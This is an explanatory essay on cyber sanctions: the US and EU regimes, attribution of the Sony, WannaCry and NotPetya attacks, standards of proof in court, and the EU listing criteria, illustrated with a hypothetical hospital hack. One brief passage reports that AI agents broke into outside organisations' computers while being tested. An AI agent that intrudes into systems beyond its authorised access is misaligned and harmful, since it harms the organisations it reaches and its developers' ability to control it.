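# Cyber sanctions: how governments punish attributed cyber-attacks, and whether the method could answer an AI agent outbreak

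## What cyber sanctions are and why governments adopted them

Cyber sanctions are asset freezes, travel bans and bans on dealings that a government imposes on named people or organisations because of cyber-attacks. The United States gained a general power to impose them in 2015 and the European Union in 2019, and Britain set up its own regime after leaving the EU. Targets have included military intelligence officers, ransomware gangs, and businesses that move money or supply technology for them. The American lists are much longer. Peters, in *Unpacking US Cyber Sanctions*, counted more than 300 people and organisations sanctioned between 2015 and January 2021. The EU had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank, writing after a meeting of officials and researchers in September 2025. Adding a name to the list is called "listing" in the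 EU and "designation" in the United States.

### The day of listing

Suppose the EU lists a programmer in a foreign intelligence service, together with the trading company that employs him on paper. Banks check their customers' names against the list, and a bank that finds a match must freeze the account. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Cyber Attackers To Face EU Sanctions*, a legal summary of the rules, the freeze covers all funds and economic resources that the listed party owns, holds or controls, so it can include property as well as money. The programmer still owns his assets but cannot sell, spend or move them.

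The listing also bars anyone within EU jurisdiction from giving the programmer or the company money or economic resources, whether directly or indirectly, such as by paying a friend who passes the money on. Lawyers call this the making-available ban. It applies to companies registered in the EU and, according to White & Case's *New EU sanctions to target malicious external cyber-attacks*, to foreign companies for any business they do there. Border officials in the member states must also turn the programmer away.

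An American designation works in much the same way but tends to reach further. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is in charge. An early order against North Korea, Federal Register's *Executive Order 13687* (2015), bars Americans from providing "funds, goods, or services" to a designated party. It requires no advance notice, on the ground that a forewarned target could transfer money instantly. John Smith, then OFAC's acting director, described the wider reach in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on the President’s Executive Order* (2015). Two parties in distant countries often price a contract in dollars, their banks route the payment through the United States, and the money is frozen there, to the surprise of people who didn't know they had any American connection. Foreign banks also tend to close designated parties' accounts voluntarily.

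All of this assumes that the target has something to lose. Sceptics at the RUSI meeting and elsewhere point out that hackers in state service often hold no assets in Western countries and rarely travel to them. On the 2015 call, a reporter asked how much money cyber-attackers actually kept in the United States, and Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, could not give a figure. He answered that thieves have to launder what they steal, and that a lot of laundered money passes through American banks at some point. That argument is reasonable for thieves but weaker for a salaried officer who breaks into a ministry to read its mail.

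### Attribution

A government must know whom to name before it can impose a sanction, and investigators can seldom learn that from a hacked computer alone. Attribution is the judgement about who carried out or ordered an attack. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study from a German foreign-policy institute, separates this judgement into technical, political and legal levels. The attack on the Hollywood studio Sony Pictures Entertainment illustrates all three.

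On 24 November 2014, staff at Sony's film studio found a red skeleton on their screens, with a threat from a group calling itself the "Guardians of Peace". Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about two journalists recruited to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) reports that malware destroyed roughly 70 percent of the company's computers. The hackers leaked internal emails and threatened cinema owners, and Sony cancelled the planned cinema release.

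In technical attribution, investigators compare the traces on the victim's machines with the tools and habits of earlier attackers. The FBI set out its grounds for blaming North Korea in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The malware that wiped the disks shared lines of code and encryption algorithms with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into it had exchanged traffic with addresses that the FBI tied to North Korea. The tools also resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. None of this is proof, because hacker groups reuse each other's malware and can plant false clues. SWP cites the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, whose attackers at first passed for Islamic State.

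Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit. A government may choose not to if the evidence is weak, the timing is bad or the announcement would expose a source. In the Sony case, the FBI moved quickly, announcing on 19 December 2014 that the North Korean government was responsible. It withheld part of its evidence, and North Korea denied the accusation.

Legal attribution assigns responsibility under the law, with evidence that can stand up in court. In the Sony case, this took nearly four years. On 6 September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, for the Sony attack and others. The same day, OFAC imposed sanctions on him and his employer.

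Sanctions fall between a public statement and a criminal prosecution, and a government can impose them without first catching the accused. Smith told reporters that OFAC needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a party meets the criteria, which is the ordinary standard for American agencies and well below the standard for a criminal conviction. The evidence still has to be good enough to defend, because a designated party can petition OFAC or sue in a federal court, and people on the EU's list can go to the EU's courts.

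### Sanctions beside the other responses

A government that has settled on a culprit can respond in several ways. The mildest is a public statement, alone or with allies, as when Czechia attributed the work of a hacking group known as APT31 to China in May 2025. A statement may embarrass the target, but it doesn't block anyone's bank account or travel.

A criminal charge puts one person at risk of arrest in any country that might extradite him. A reporter on the 2015 call described the usual method as waiting for the suspect to take a holiday somewhere like Thailand. A suspect who stays at home faces few consequences. Charges also require strong evidence, and participants at the RUSI meeting pointed out that British prosecutors set a high threshold and that an arrest is usually unlikely. Britain therefore sanctions people without charging them in cases where the United States would do both.

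Expelling diplomats punishes the state behind an attack but not the hackers who carried it out. The state's embassy loses staff, possibly including intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and the state commonly expels a similar number of diplomats in return. Expulsion is useless against criminal gangs, which have no diplomats.

Governments can issue statements, bring charges and order expulsions by themselves, but sanctions depend on third parties. A freeze works through the banks, suppliers and payment services that must refuse the target's business, and it can apply to a company as easily as to a person. Governments often combine these tools. Former American officials at the RUSI meeting thought that sanctions had limited effect alone and worked better alongside indictments, technical warnings and diplomatic protests. They may well be right, but if a gang falls apart in the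 same month that it is sanctioned and indicted and its servers are seized, it is difficult to say how much the sanctions contributed.

### Coercing, constraining, signalling

Another complaint in RUSI's paper is that governments often announce cyber sanctions without saying what behaviour they want to change. Sanctions can serve three purposes, and a listing that fails at one may do well at another.

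Coercing means getting the target, or the state behind it, to change its conduct. It succeeds if the kind of attack that drew the sanction becomes less common after the listing and nothing else, such as an arrest or an unrelated diplomatic deal, explains the fall better. Coercing also includes deterring people who are still only considering an attack, which Daniel wanted the American power to do. Successful deterrence is the hardest to observe because the evidence for it would be attacks that never took place.

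Constraining a target is a more modest aim than coercing it. The target may want to attack as much as ever but has less money, worse equipment or fewer willing partners. Signs of constraint include closed accounts, suppliers who stop dealing with the target, and a gang having to start again under a new name. Attacks can still continue. RUSI's participants judged that North Korea's hackers had kept stealing cryptocurrency, but that sanctions and seizures together had made it far harder for them to turn it into cash. If they are right, the measures constrained the hackers but did not coerce them into stopping.

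Signalling means publicly telling others, mainly governments and companies, that someone broke a rule. A government can always claim that its signal succeeded, because making the announcement sends it. A stricter test is therefore needed: other governments repeat the attribution or add the same names to their own sanctions lists, and someone later treats the case as a precedent. Signalling can also backfire, as Russian intelligence officers have sometimes won praise at home after the United States sanctioned them.

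The purpose of sanctions affects the choice of target. Six months after the United States created its cyber sanctions power, the Washington think tank CNAS (2015) saw a temptation to designate low-level operatives with little business in the country, which would "send a message" with little diplomatic friction. It wanted economically important targets instead. Sanctions constrain a large company that profits from stolen designs more than they constrain a junior officer, but the company's government will certainly object.

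### From Sony Pictures to the EU framework

President Obama had promised a "proportional response" to the Sony attack, and on 2 January 2015 he signed Executive Order 13687. OFAC used it to designate ten officials and three organisations. The organisations were North Korea's main intelligence agency and two trading corporations (Sillers, 2015, *Obama imposes new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks*). Good Morning America reported that American officials called these the first sanctions imposed in response to a cyber-attack.

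Friedman, a former Treasury official and federal prosecutor, makes an informed guess about the debate inside the administration, and words it as a guess. In his account, some officials probably objected that Sony had neglected its own security and that rescuing it would encourage other companies to do the same. Others probably saw the attack as a foreign state coercing an American business over a film, which the government could not let pass. Friedman also doubts that the attack amounted to the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that American law requires before a president may use emergency economic powers. This doubt applies less to the January order than he allows, because Obama used it to widen an emergency dating from 2008 rather than declare a new one, and cited breaches of UN resolutions and human rights abuses alongside the hack.

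Under the January order, OFAC could designate people for being North Korean officials, or for helping the government or ruling party, but not for hacking. The United States could respond this way only because it already had a sanctions programme against North Korea. If the attackers had worked from a country without one, OFAC would have had no programme under which to sanction them.

Obama closed the gap on 1 April 2015 with Executive Order 13694, which allows sanctions for significant malicious cyber activity wherever it comes from. OFAC sanctioned nobody under the order that day. Officials modelled it on existing powers against terrorists and drug traffickers, which also target conduct rather than nationality. Daniel said the order was meant for hackers whom police and diplomats could not reach because they lived under weak laws or because their government was complicit or ignored their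 activity. He also hoped allies would create similar regimes, since several countries freezing assets together could do real financial damage.

Sanctions did not appear to deter North Korea, which was already cut off from most of the world economy. Friedman recounts that its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and released WannaCry in May 2017. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, and the hackers demanded payment to unlock them.

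WannaCry was as much a problem for Europe as for the United States. On 19 June 2017 the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, adopted the "cyber diplomacy toolbox", a framework for joint diplomatic responses to attacks that fall short of armed conflict. NotPetya, one of the costliest attacks on record, followed days later. The toolbox let governments act together, but they still had no sanctions regime designed for listing people over cyber-attacks. According to Sanctions Intel, a sanctions database, the member states called for one at the European Council of 18 October 2018, and the Council of the EU established it on 17 May 2019. Every listing needs a unanimous vote, as DW reported at the time. The first listings followed in July 2020, and the Council of the EU's *Cyber-attacks* (2025) announced that ministers had extended the sanctions framework to May 2028.

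The people who designed these powers were targeting hostile overseas hackers. Daniel spoke of "the worst of the worst" among them, and Smith assured reporters that the government did not mean to "stifle technological innovations". In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers while the agents' developers were testing them. Such a developer has a public name, a bank and an office, and its home country's courts and regulators can act against it without sanctions. An intrusion can also happen without anyone at the company ordering or wanting it. These differences raise the question of whether sanctions designed for hostile hackers suit harm done by a company's AI agents.

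## How an attribution becomes a sanctions listing

Before a government can freeze a hacker's bank account, it has to turn traces on damaged computers into a legal document that names him and that a judge may later examine. Forensic investigators, intelligence agencies, ministers and lawyers all work on the case, and it can fail at any stage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks less than seven weeks apart in 2017, led to sanctions in the United States and the EU. In the SWP study, Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze examine how the EU handled these and three other attacks.

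### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began on 12 May 2017 and lasted only a few days. It was a worm as well as ransomware, so it spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It relied on EternalBlue, a method stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for exploiting a flaw in Windows. According to SWP, British health services cancelled more than 19,000 treatments, and the total damage came to about four billion dollars. The ransoms were trivial by comparison. The hackers had left an off switch in the code and would have had to unlock each victim's computer by hand, which made the attack poorly suited to extortion, and their motive remains unclear.

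NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, so it reached both Ukrainian and foreign companies that used the program. Once inside a network, NotPetya collected administrators' passwords and used them to copy itself to other machines. Victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin and an email address at a Berlin provider, which immediately blocked the account. The ransom demand was a disguise, since NotPetya permanently destroyed data. It hit around 49,000 systems in 65 countries and cost about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk and the freight company TNT Express each put their losses at over $300 million.

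### From traces to a culprit

Victims' own staff, security companies and national response teams do most of the forensic work. In May 2017 the security company Symantec found earlier versions of WannaCry, apparently test runs, that resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacker group tied to North Korea. WannaCry also used the same passwords for compressed files as the malware from the Sony attack. Two other researchers doubted that WannaCry came from North Korea. NotPetya was harder to attribute. Its code resembled that of earlier attacks on Ukraine, but this was weak evidence because hackers often reuse malware.

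A victim can stall a case at this stage by keeping quiet. In Cloud Hopper, an espionage campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems, Hewlett Packard Enterprise withheld information about affected clients because it feared legal liability.

Intelligence agencies can add evidence that no victim has. Dutch intelligence reportedly hacked the security cameras in a building where Russian hackers worked and identified some of them as intelligence officers. Agencies usually state how confident they are in their conclusions. In June 2017 the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, linked WannaCry to North Korea's main intelligence agency with "moderate certainty". In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was highly certain that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was behind NotPetya. The CIA published no evidence.

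Many EU governments can't make such a judgement themselves. SWP names Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Austria, France and Germany among the few with both the skills and the willingness to share what they find. The others depend on them, or on the United States and Britain.

Ministers then decide whether to accuse anyone. Within the EU each government decides for itself, as Schulze complained in PortSwigger's *Cyber sanctions can send a powerful message*. The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry on 18 December 2017. (SWP also gives June 2017 for the American attribution, but that is when the agencies made their assessment.) In mid-February 2018 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) blamed Russia for NotPetya, and Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland backed them. On 16 April 2018 the Council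 of the EU condemned both attacks without naming a culprit.

A government may also hesitate for years before publicly attributing an attack on itself. Hackers broke into the Bundestag, the German parliament, in spring 2015, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency blamed the Russian state a year later. The German government waited until autumn 2018 to publicly endorse the view that the GRU was behind the hacker group.

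### From a culprit to a listing

An EU listing starts with a proposal from a member state or from the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief. Diplomats from the member states examine the evidence in a working group on cyber issues, with help from the Council's lawyers. They also ask INTCEN, the EU's intelligence analysis unit, for an assessment, though INTCEN largely depends on what national intelligence services choose to send. The member states' ambassadors then decide whether the case is ready for ministers, who must agree unanimously. A single government can therefore block a listing by voting against it or, if it holds crucial evidence, by not sharing it.

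Besides identifying the attacker, the lawyers have to show that the attack came from outside the EU and had, or could have had, a "significant effect". In the recitals of Decision 2019/797, the Council of the EU also said that sanctions should focus on attacks that are "wilfully carried out". SWP found these criteria hard to apply to forensic evidence, which seldom shows what an attacker intended. The legal categories also overlap, because an intruder who installs malware on a system almost always alters its data too.

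An attempted attack on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague shows how far a sanctions case can differ from a criminal case. In April 2018 four GRU officers parked a car next to the OPCW's building with equipment for imitating its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence caught them and seized their phones, laptops and taxi receipts, some of which linked them directly to GRU headquarters. A Dutch intelligence officer explained that Dutch law punishes attempting a hack but not preparing one. The four also held diplomatic passports, so the Dutch put them on a plane home.

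The EU could still list all four, because its framework covers attempts. But the attempt only narrowly met the regulation's definition of a cyber-attack, which covers unauthorised access to systems, interference with systems, interference with data and interception of data. Bendiek and Schulze (2021) compared the five attacks against these criteria in a table in *Cyber Sanctions*, and found that the OPCW case met only the last.

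The EU also listed a GRU unit for NotPetya without a European prosecution. German federal police opened an investigation in 2017 but never had enough evidence for an arrest warrant or charges, according to SWP. Germany nevertheless joined the other member states in the listing.

The US executive branch can impose sanctions without waiting for other countries. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (2023), a comparison of American, European and British cases, dates the Treasury's sanctions on Russian hackers for election interference and other attacks to 15 March 2018. These sanctions covered NotPetya and came a month after the public accusation. OFAC's September 2018 sanctions on Park Jin Hyok and his employer, Chosun Expo, covered both WannaCry and the Sony attack. The EU listed Chosun Expo over WannaCry and the GRU's Unit 74455 over NotPetya on 30 July 2020, according to the amendment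 date in the consolidated text of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019).

### Standards of proof

Anyone on the EU's list can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the listing, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice. The standard these courts apply comes from a terrorism case. In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list at the request of the United States, and the EU froze his funds. When the European Commission later decided to keep him listed, its only evidence was a summary of reasons from the UN.

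Kadi won. According to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013), the General Court found that most of the reasons were too vague and that nobody had shown him the evidence. On appeal, in the judgment known as Kadi II, the Court of Justice accepted that most of the reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, according to *Commission v. Kadi*, a note on the case. But once he disputed them, the EU authorities had to produce evidence, and they had none.

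Under Kadi II, a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges must check whether the facts are true, not just whether the accusation sounds plausible. The authority that made the listing bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't have to produce all its evidence. Judges must disregard any reason that the evidence before them doesn't support, though one well-supported reason can be enough to uphold the listing.

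American courts are more deferential. They ask whether OFAC acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence, and they give the executive a lot of discretion on national security. The government can also show classified evidence to the judge without disclosing it to the designated person or his lawyers. Kadi sued over his American designation too, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 2012.

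To sanction someone in Britain, a minister needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the person was involved in the relevant activity. Suspicion is weaker than belief, and a minister can reasonably suspect someone who later turns out to be innocent. Judges can hear secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the sanctioned person's interests but generally can't discuss that evidence with them.

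These standards are hard to rank by strictness because they apply to different decisions. The British test and OFAC's "reasonable cause to believe" concern what officials must think when they impose sanctions, while the Kadi II test concerns what judges must find if someone challenges the decision. None of them requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. For cyber-attacks, differences in how each system treats secret evidence may matter more, since much of the best evidence comes from spying.

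### Secret intelligence in EU courts

In Kadi II, the Court of Justice accepted that security can justify withholding evidence from the listed person, but not from the judges. The judges decide whether the need for secrecy is genuine, and can try to reduce the disadvantage to the person, for instance by providing a summary. They may also give less weight to evidence the person had no chance to answer. If the authority refuses to show the court the material, the judges must decide the case on what remains.

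This is awkward for the Council because the intelligence usually belongs to a national service, often an American or British one, which would have to trust EU institutions, other governments and a court with it. If the Dutch had wanted to use their camera footage in such a case, they would have risked revealing how they got it, and the hackers could have cut off their access. A service might reasonably decide that freezing an account that may be empty isn't worth losing a source.

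It is safer to build a file from material that is already public, such as American criminal charges and security companies' reports. SWP found that the WannaCry listing rested mainly on information from the American security services. The American case against Park drew on about 1,000 email and social media accounts, more evidence than the EU had gathered itself. This helps explain why the EU often acts after the United States, though the Council must still defend its own decision and can't rely on a public accusation alone.

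### Listing a military unit without accusing its state

The Council of the EU wrote in recital 9 of Decision 2019/797 that applying sanctions "does not amount to" attributing a cyber-attack to a country outside the EU. Accusing a state remains a sovereign political decision. In principle, the EU can therefore punish a hacker without taking a position on whether he acted for his government.

The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) lists "Impuls" LLC, a Russian company that supplied cover, servers and payments for hacking operations. A GRU officer owns the company, but it has no formal connection to the Russian state. The Council could list such a company for what it supplied, even if it could not prove who gave the orders.

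The distinction is much harder to maintain for Unit 74455, at least as a statement about who carried out the attack. In the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts, the Council identified the unit as part of the General Staff of the Russian armed forces and held it responsible for NotPetya. International law treats the official acts of a country's armed forces as acts of that country, so if the unit carried out the attack in its official role, Russia did too.

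The remaining difference between listing a unit and accusing its state is mainly legal and diplomatic. The EU listed the unit without formally declaring that Russia had broken international law, so it did not have to prove that claim. A cautious member state could also vote for the freeze without making an accusation in its own name. SWP counted only six of the 27 member states that publicly reaffirmed the 2020 sanctions against Russia. The distinction probably makes unanimity easier to reach but weakens the message.

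On 13 July 2026 the EU's High Representative issued a statement on the role of the Russian state together with a new set of listings, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026) reported that the EU singled out the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Council added four organisations to the cyber list that day (Impuls, two internet hosting companies and a hacker group called Z-Pentest), but not the 16th Centre. Accusing a state agency is therefore still a separate decision from listing it.

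### Months from attack to listing

The table shows the time from the start of each attack to the first sanctions over it. For the EU, the final column excludes time before 17 May 2019, because the EU had no cyber sanctions framework until then. The United States had the power to impose cyber sanctions throughout. Months are rounded, and delays are given as ranges where the calculation uses only the year or month of the attack.

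| Attack | Date of attack | Sanctions by | Date of sanctions | Months from attack | Months with a cyber sanctions power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag | 30 April 2015 | EU | 22 October 2020 | 66 | 17 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | US | 6 September 2018 | 16 | 16 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | EU | 30 July 2020 | 39 | 14 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | US | 15 March 2018 | 9 | 9 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | EU | 30 July 2020 | 37 | 14 |
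| Estonian ministries | 2020 | EU | 27 January 2025 | 49–61 | 49–61 |
| Danish water utility | December 2024 | EU | 13 July 2026 | 18–19 | 18–19 |

SWP blamed the EU's delays on difficult forensics, parallel procedures in Brussels and the national capitals, and the need for unanimity. These surely matter, but for the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, more than half of the delay passed before the EU had a cyber sanctions framework. The Estonian case is better evidence that the EU is slow, because the framework already existed and the listing still took at least four years. Good evidence does not guarantee a quick listing either. The Dutch published their OPCW findings in October 2018, but the EU did not list the four officers until July 2020, in the same batch as those responsible for WannaCry and NotPetya.

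The Danish case was much quicker. The Council dated Z-Pentest's attack on the utility to December 2024, and *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, dates the listing act to 13 July 2026. This one case doesn't show that listings are getting faster. Four months earlier, the EU had listed a company for supporting hacks that took place in 2022 and 2023, according to Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack* (2026).

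### The SWP study and what has changed

As well as its speed, Bendiek and Schulze criticized the EU for imposing the same kinds of sanctions for NotPetya as for ordinary espionage, although NotPetya did far more damage. The EU listed people over the Bundestag hack but not over the theft and leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, a much clearer attempt to influence an election. It also published far less evidence than American prosecutors did. The study recommended majority voting, more public evidence, and a common scale for expressing confidence in an attribution.

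These are good criticisms, but all five attacks in the study ended in listings, so the study can't show how many attributions failed to lead to one, or whether most of those failed for lack of evidence or lack of political will. It also didn't examine how the intelligence services exchange information with one another, which may be where many cases stall.

Some of Bendiek and Schulze's worries now look less serious. They feared that Brexit had weakened the EU's ability to attribute attacks, because Britain no longer shared intelligence through INTCEN. But in July 2026 the EU and Britain imposed cyber sanctions simultaneously for the first time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK*. Public accusations can also come faster. On the day of the sanctions, an EU statement blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for targeting Polish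 heat and power plants, among other things. Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia’s cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026) connects this with an attack on 29 December 2025, less than seven months earlier.

SWP itself had become more doubtful about sanctions by then. Its paper *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) argued that sanctions had largely been exhausted in the confrontation with the main hostile states, and called for governments to put more effort into joint technical investigations and making attacks harder to carry out. The EU adopted its largest cyber sanctions package less than two years later.

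Listings still require unanimity, and the published reasons can still be very thin. The Council of the EU's July 2026 regulation gives its reasons for listing Z-Pentest in three sentences. They describe the group, mention the Danish attack and conclude that Z-Pentest is responsible for attacks with a significant effect. They don't explain how investigators connected the group to the water utility, or what the attack did there. If Z-Pentest challenged the listing in court, the Council would have to supply that evidence.

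## What the EU framework of 2019 allows

The Council of the EU set out its rules on cyber sanctions in two acts with much the same wording. Decision 2019/797 commits the member states to the policy and contains the travel ban. Regulation 2019/796 puts into effect the asset freeze and the ban on making funds or economic resources available to those listed, and it binds banks and companies directly, without the need for national laws. The Council can list someone only if a cyber-attack has a link to somewhere outside the EU and a significant effect, and the person is connected to the attack.

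Suppose a criminal gang outside the EU breaks into a Dutch company that runs appointment software for hospitals. The gang uses the company's servers to lock the records of 120 hospitals: 70 in the Netherlands, 35 in Belgium and 15 in Austria. The hospitals postpone 18,000 treatments over six days and lose €45 million. The gang also copies 900,000 patients' records and collects a €3 million ransom from the software company. It rents its own servers from a foreign hosting company that has ignored 40 complaints about the gang.

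### The attack and the question of intent

The Council of the EU counts four kinds of action as cyber-attacks: getting into an information system, interfering with the system, interfering with data, and intercepting data. A single laptop can be an information system, and data interference includes stealing data, money or intellectual property. The action must also lack the permission of the owner or another right holder, or break EU or national law. A stranger who gets into a hospital's network and only looks around has therefore carried out a cyber-attack, but a tester the hospital hired to break in has not. The gang's actions clearly count, because it broke in, locked records and stole data.

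None of this mentions intent. The phrase about attacks "wilfully carried out" appears only in the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019), where ministers explained that focusing on such attacks would make sanctions a better deterrent. EU courts use preambles to interpret unclear provisions, but don't let them override the articles. The drafters also knew how to require intent explicitly, as they did in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019), where the ban on helping someone evade a freeze applies only to people who act "knowingly and intentionally".

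The word "attack" normally implies a purpose, and so do verbs such as "planning" and "directing" in the listing criteria. No court appears to have settled whether a listing requires intent, which matters for intrusions that nobody ordered, such as those by AI agents. The Council could probably list someone for a reckless intrusion, but the lack of intent would be one of that person's best arguments in court. The attacker need not have targeted Europe. The GRU hid NotPetya in Ukrainian tax software, and the Council still cited the damage to companies in the EU.

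### The link to somewhere outside the EU

The attack must be an external threat to the EU or a member state. Any one of four links is enough:

- The attack starts outside the EU, or the attacker carries it out from there.
- It uses infrastructure outside the EU.
- The attacker is based or operates outside the EU.
- Someone operating outside the EU supports, directs or controls the attack.

The hospital attack has all four. The infrastructure link is very easy to meet, since it covers a student in Lyon who attacks a French hospital through a rented server in Singapore. French police would normally deal with him, but the articles don't exclude him.

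The Council can also list Europeans. Member states don't have to apply the travel ban to their own nationals, and this exception would be unnecessary if only foreigners could be listed. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), ML.Cloud, one of the two hosting companies the Council listed in July 2026, is registered in Riga, Latvia.

The Council also named the systems it most wanted to protect, including energy, transport, banking, health care, drinking water, elections, classified information, undersea cables and satellites. The list is open-ended, so an attack on something else can qualify. Attacks on the EU's institutions and missions abroad count as threats to the EU itself.

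### A significant effect

The Council gave seven factors for deciding whether an effect is significant. The table applies them to the hospital attack.

| Factor | Hospital attack |
|---|---|
| Scope, scale, impact or severity of the disruption | 18,000 postponed treatments over six days |
| Number of people or organisations affected | 120 hospitals, the software company and 900,000 patients |
| Number of member states concerned | Three |
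| Economic loss | €45 million, plus the ransom |
| Economic benefit to the attacker | €3 million |
| Amount or nature of the stolen data | 900,000 patients' records |
| Nature of the commercially sensitive data accessed | None |

Any one factor can be enough, and none has a threshold. *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a Chinese company listed in March 2026 had supported operations that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states. Yet the Council named only one specific attack in its reasons for listing Z-Pentest, the one on a Danish water utility. An attack that locks one dentist's computer for an afternoon and costs €500 surely does not have a significant effect. Ministers have a lot of discretion between these extremes, which probably helps them agree but makes it hard to predict which attacks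 will count as significant.

An attempted attack qualifies for sanctions if its effect could have been significant. If the software company had caught the gang before it locked anything, the Council would have had to base its case on what the gang was about to do. Its main evidence would have been the gang's access to 120 hospitals' records, even though nobody had lost any money.

The EU can also respond to attacks on other countries and on international organisations, if ministers consider this necessary for the foreign-policy aims in Article 21 of the Treaty on European Union. Those aims include peace, democracy and international security, so this condition is not hard to meet. The EU could have listed the gang even if it had hit only hospitals in Moldova. The Council's reasons for listing Chosun Expo in 2020, for example, included the attack on Sony and the theft from Bangladesh's central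 bank.

It is less clear whether a failed attack on a victim outside the EU qualifies. The paragraph on such victims covers attacks "with a significant effect" and doesn't mention attempts, but the article's opening paragraph includes attempts among such attacks. The OPCW case didn't settle this because, although the OPCW is an international organisation, its wireless network was in The Hague, so the Council could also treat the attempt as a threat to the Netherlands.

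### Who can be listed

The Council can list people and organisations that are responsible for an attack, those that support it or are otherwise involved, and those associated with anyone in the first two groups. In the hospital case, the gang's members are responsible, and the hosting company gave technical support. A business partner who keeps the gang's money in his own name is probably associated with it, even if he has never hacked anything.

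The Council can hold people responsible for attacks they did not carry out themselves. It listed Igor Kostyukov, the head of the GRU, because a unit under his command had hacked the Bundestag. In July 2026 it also held the owner of Media Land, a Russian hosting company, responsible for attacks that criminals had carried out using the company's services.

EU courts have interpreted similar criteria broadly in cases about sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice rejects Russian National Settlement Depository's delisting appeal* (2026) describes a ruling that upheld a wide definition of "support" for the Russian government. The EU had listed the company, Russia's central securities depository, for giving the government material support.

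The Court of Justice took a similar approach to association in the case of Elena Timchenko, the wife of Gennady Timchenko, a sanctioned Russian businessman. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the court required common interests beyond the marriage, but not a shared business or any formal legal structure. The Council therefore couldn't list the gang leader's wife merely for being married to him, but it would have a much better case if she held property for him.

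### Facilitating an attack by omission

Both acts let the Council list anyone involved in an attack by "facilitating" it, "whether by action or omission". Neither act defines an omission. On the broadest reading, the Dutch software company could be listed if it had left a known flaw unrepaired for five months and the gang had used it. Listing a victim this way would be absurd, and hard to reconcile with the preamble's focus on wilful attacks, since the company never wanted one.

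A more sensible reading requires that someone knew about the attack, or had good reason to know, and could have stopped it. In most legal systems, it also matters whether they had a duty to act. The hosting company fits this reading well, because it had 40 complaints about the gang and could have closed the gang's account at any time. An official who protects a gang by ignoring police requests might fit too. A parent company that knows what its subsidiary is doing is a harder case, because much would depend on how much control it actually had and how clear the warnings were.

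A ruling under the Ukraine sanctions also dealt with "facilitating". According to Global Sanctions' *EU General Court rejects Beloglazov’s Russia de-listing case* (2026), the General Court agreed with the Council that Dimitry Beloglazov had facilitated the evasion of sanctions by taking part in a scheme to buy the businessman Oleg Deripaska's stake in a company. Because this conduct was plainly active, the ruling does little to clarify whether an omission can count as facilitating.

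The Council has so far been cautious with the clause. It accused Media Land of offering services that hid customers' identities and resisted police takedowns, when it could have accused the company of failing to act on complaints. None of the 12 listings in the July 2026 package relied on an omission alone. Lawyers can therefore argue for a wide reading based on the wording, but they have little practice to cite.

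### Proposal, vote and renewal

A member state or the High Representative can propose a listing, which ministers must approve unanimously. In the hospital case, the Netherlands could propose listing both the gang and the hosting company. A government that wanted to protect its relations with the hosting company's home country could block the company's listing, and the others might then settle for listing the gang alone.

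Every change to the list requires unanimity, so one government can block a removal as well as an addition. The listings also expire unless all the governments agree to extend them, so a single refusal could end every listing at once.

The Council must tell the people it lists why it listed them, directly if it has their address and otherwise through a public notice. They can submit objections or new evidence, which the Council must consider. Dumortier, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) stress that the reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete", a standard from earlier case law. In the hospital case, the Council should identify the attack and explain what the hosting company did for the gang, because a general accusation of helping cybercriminals would not be enough.

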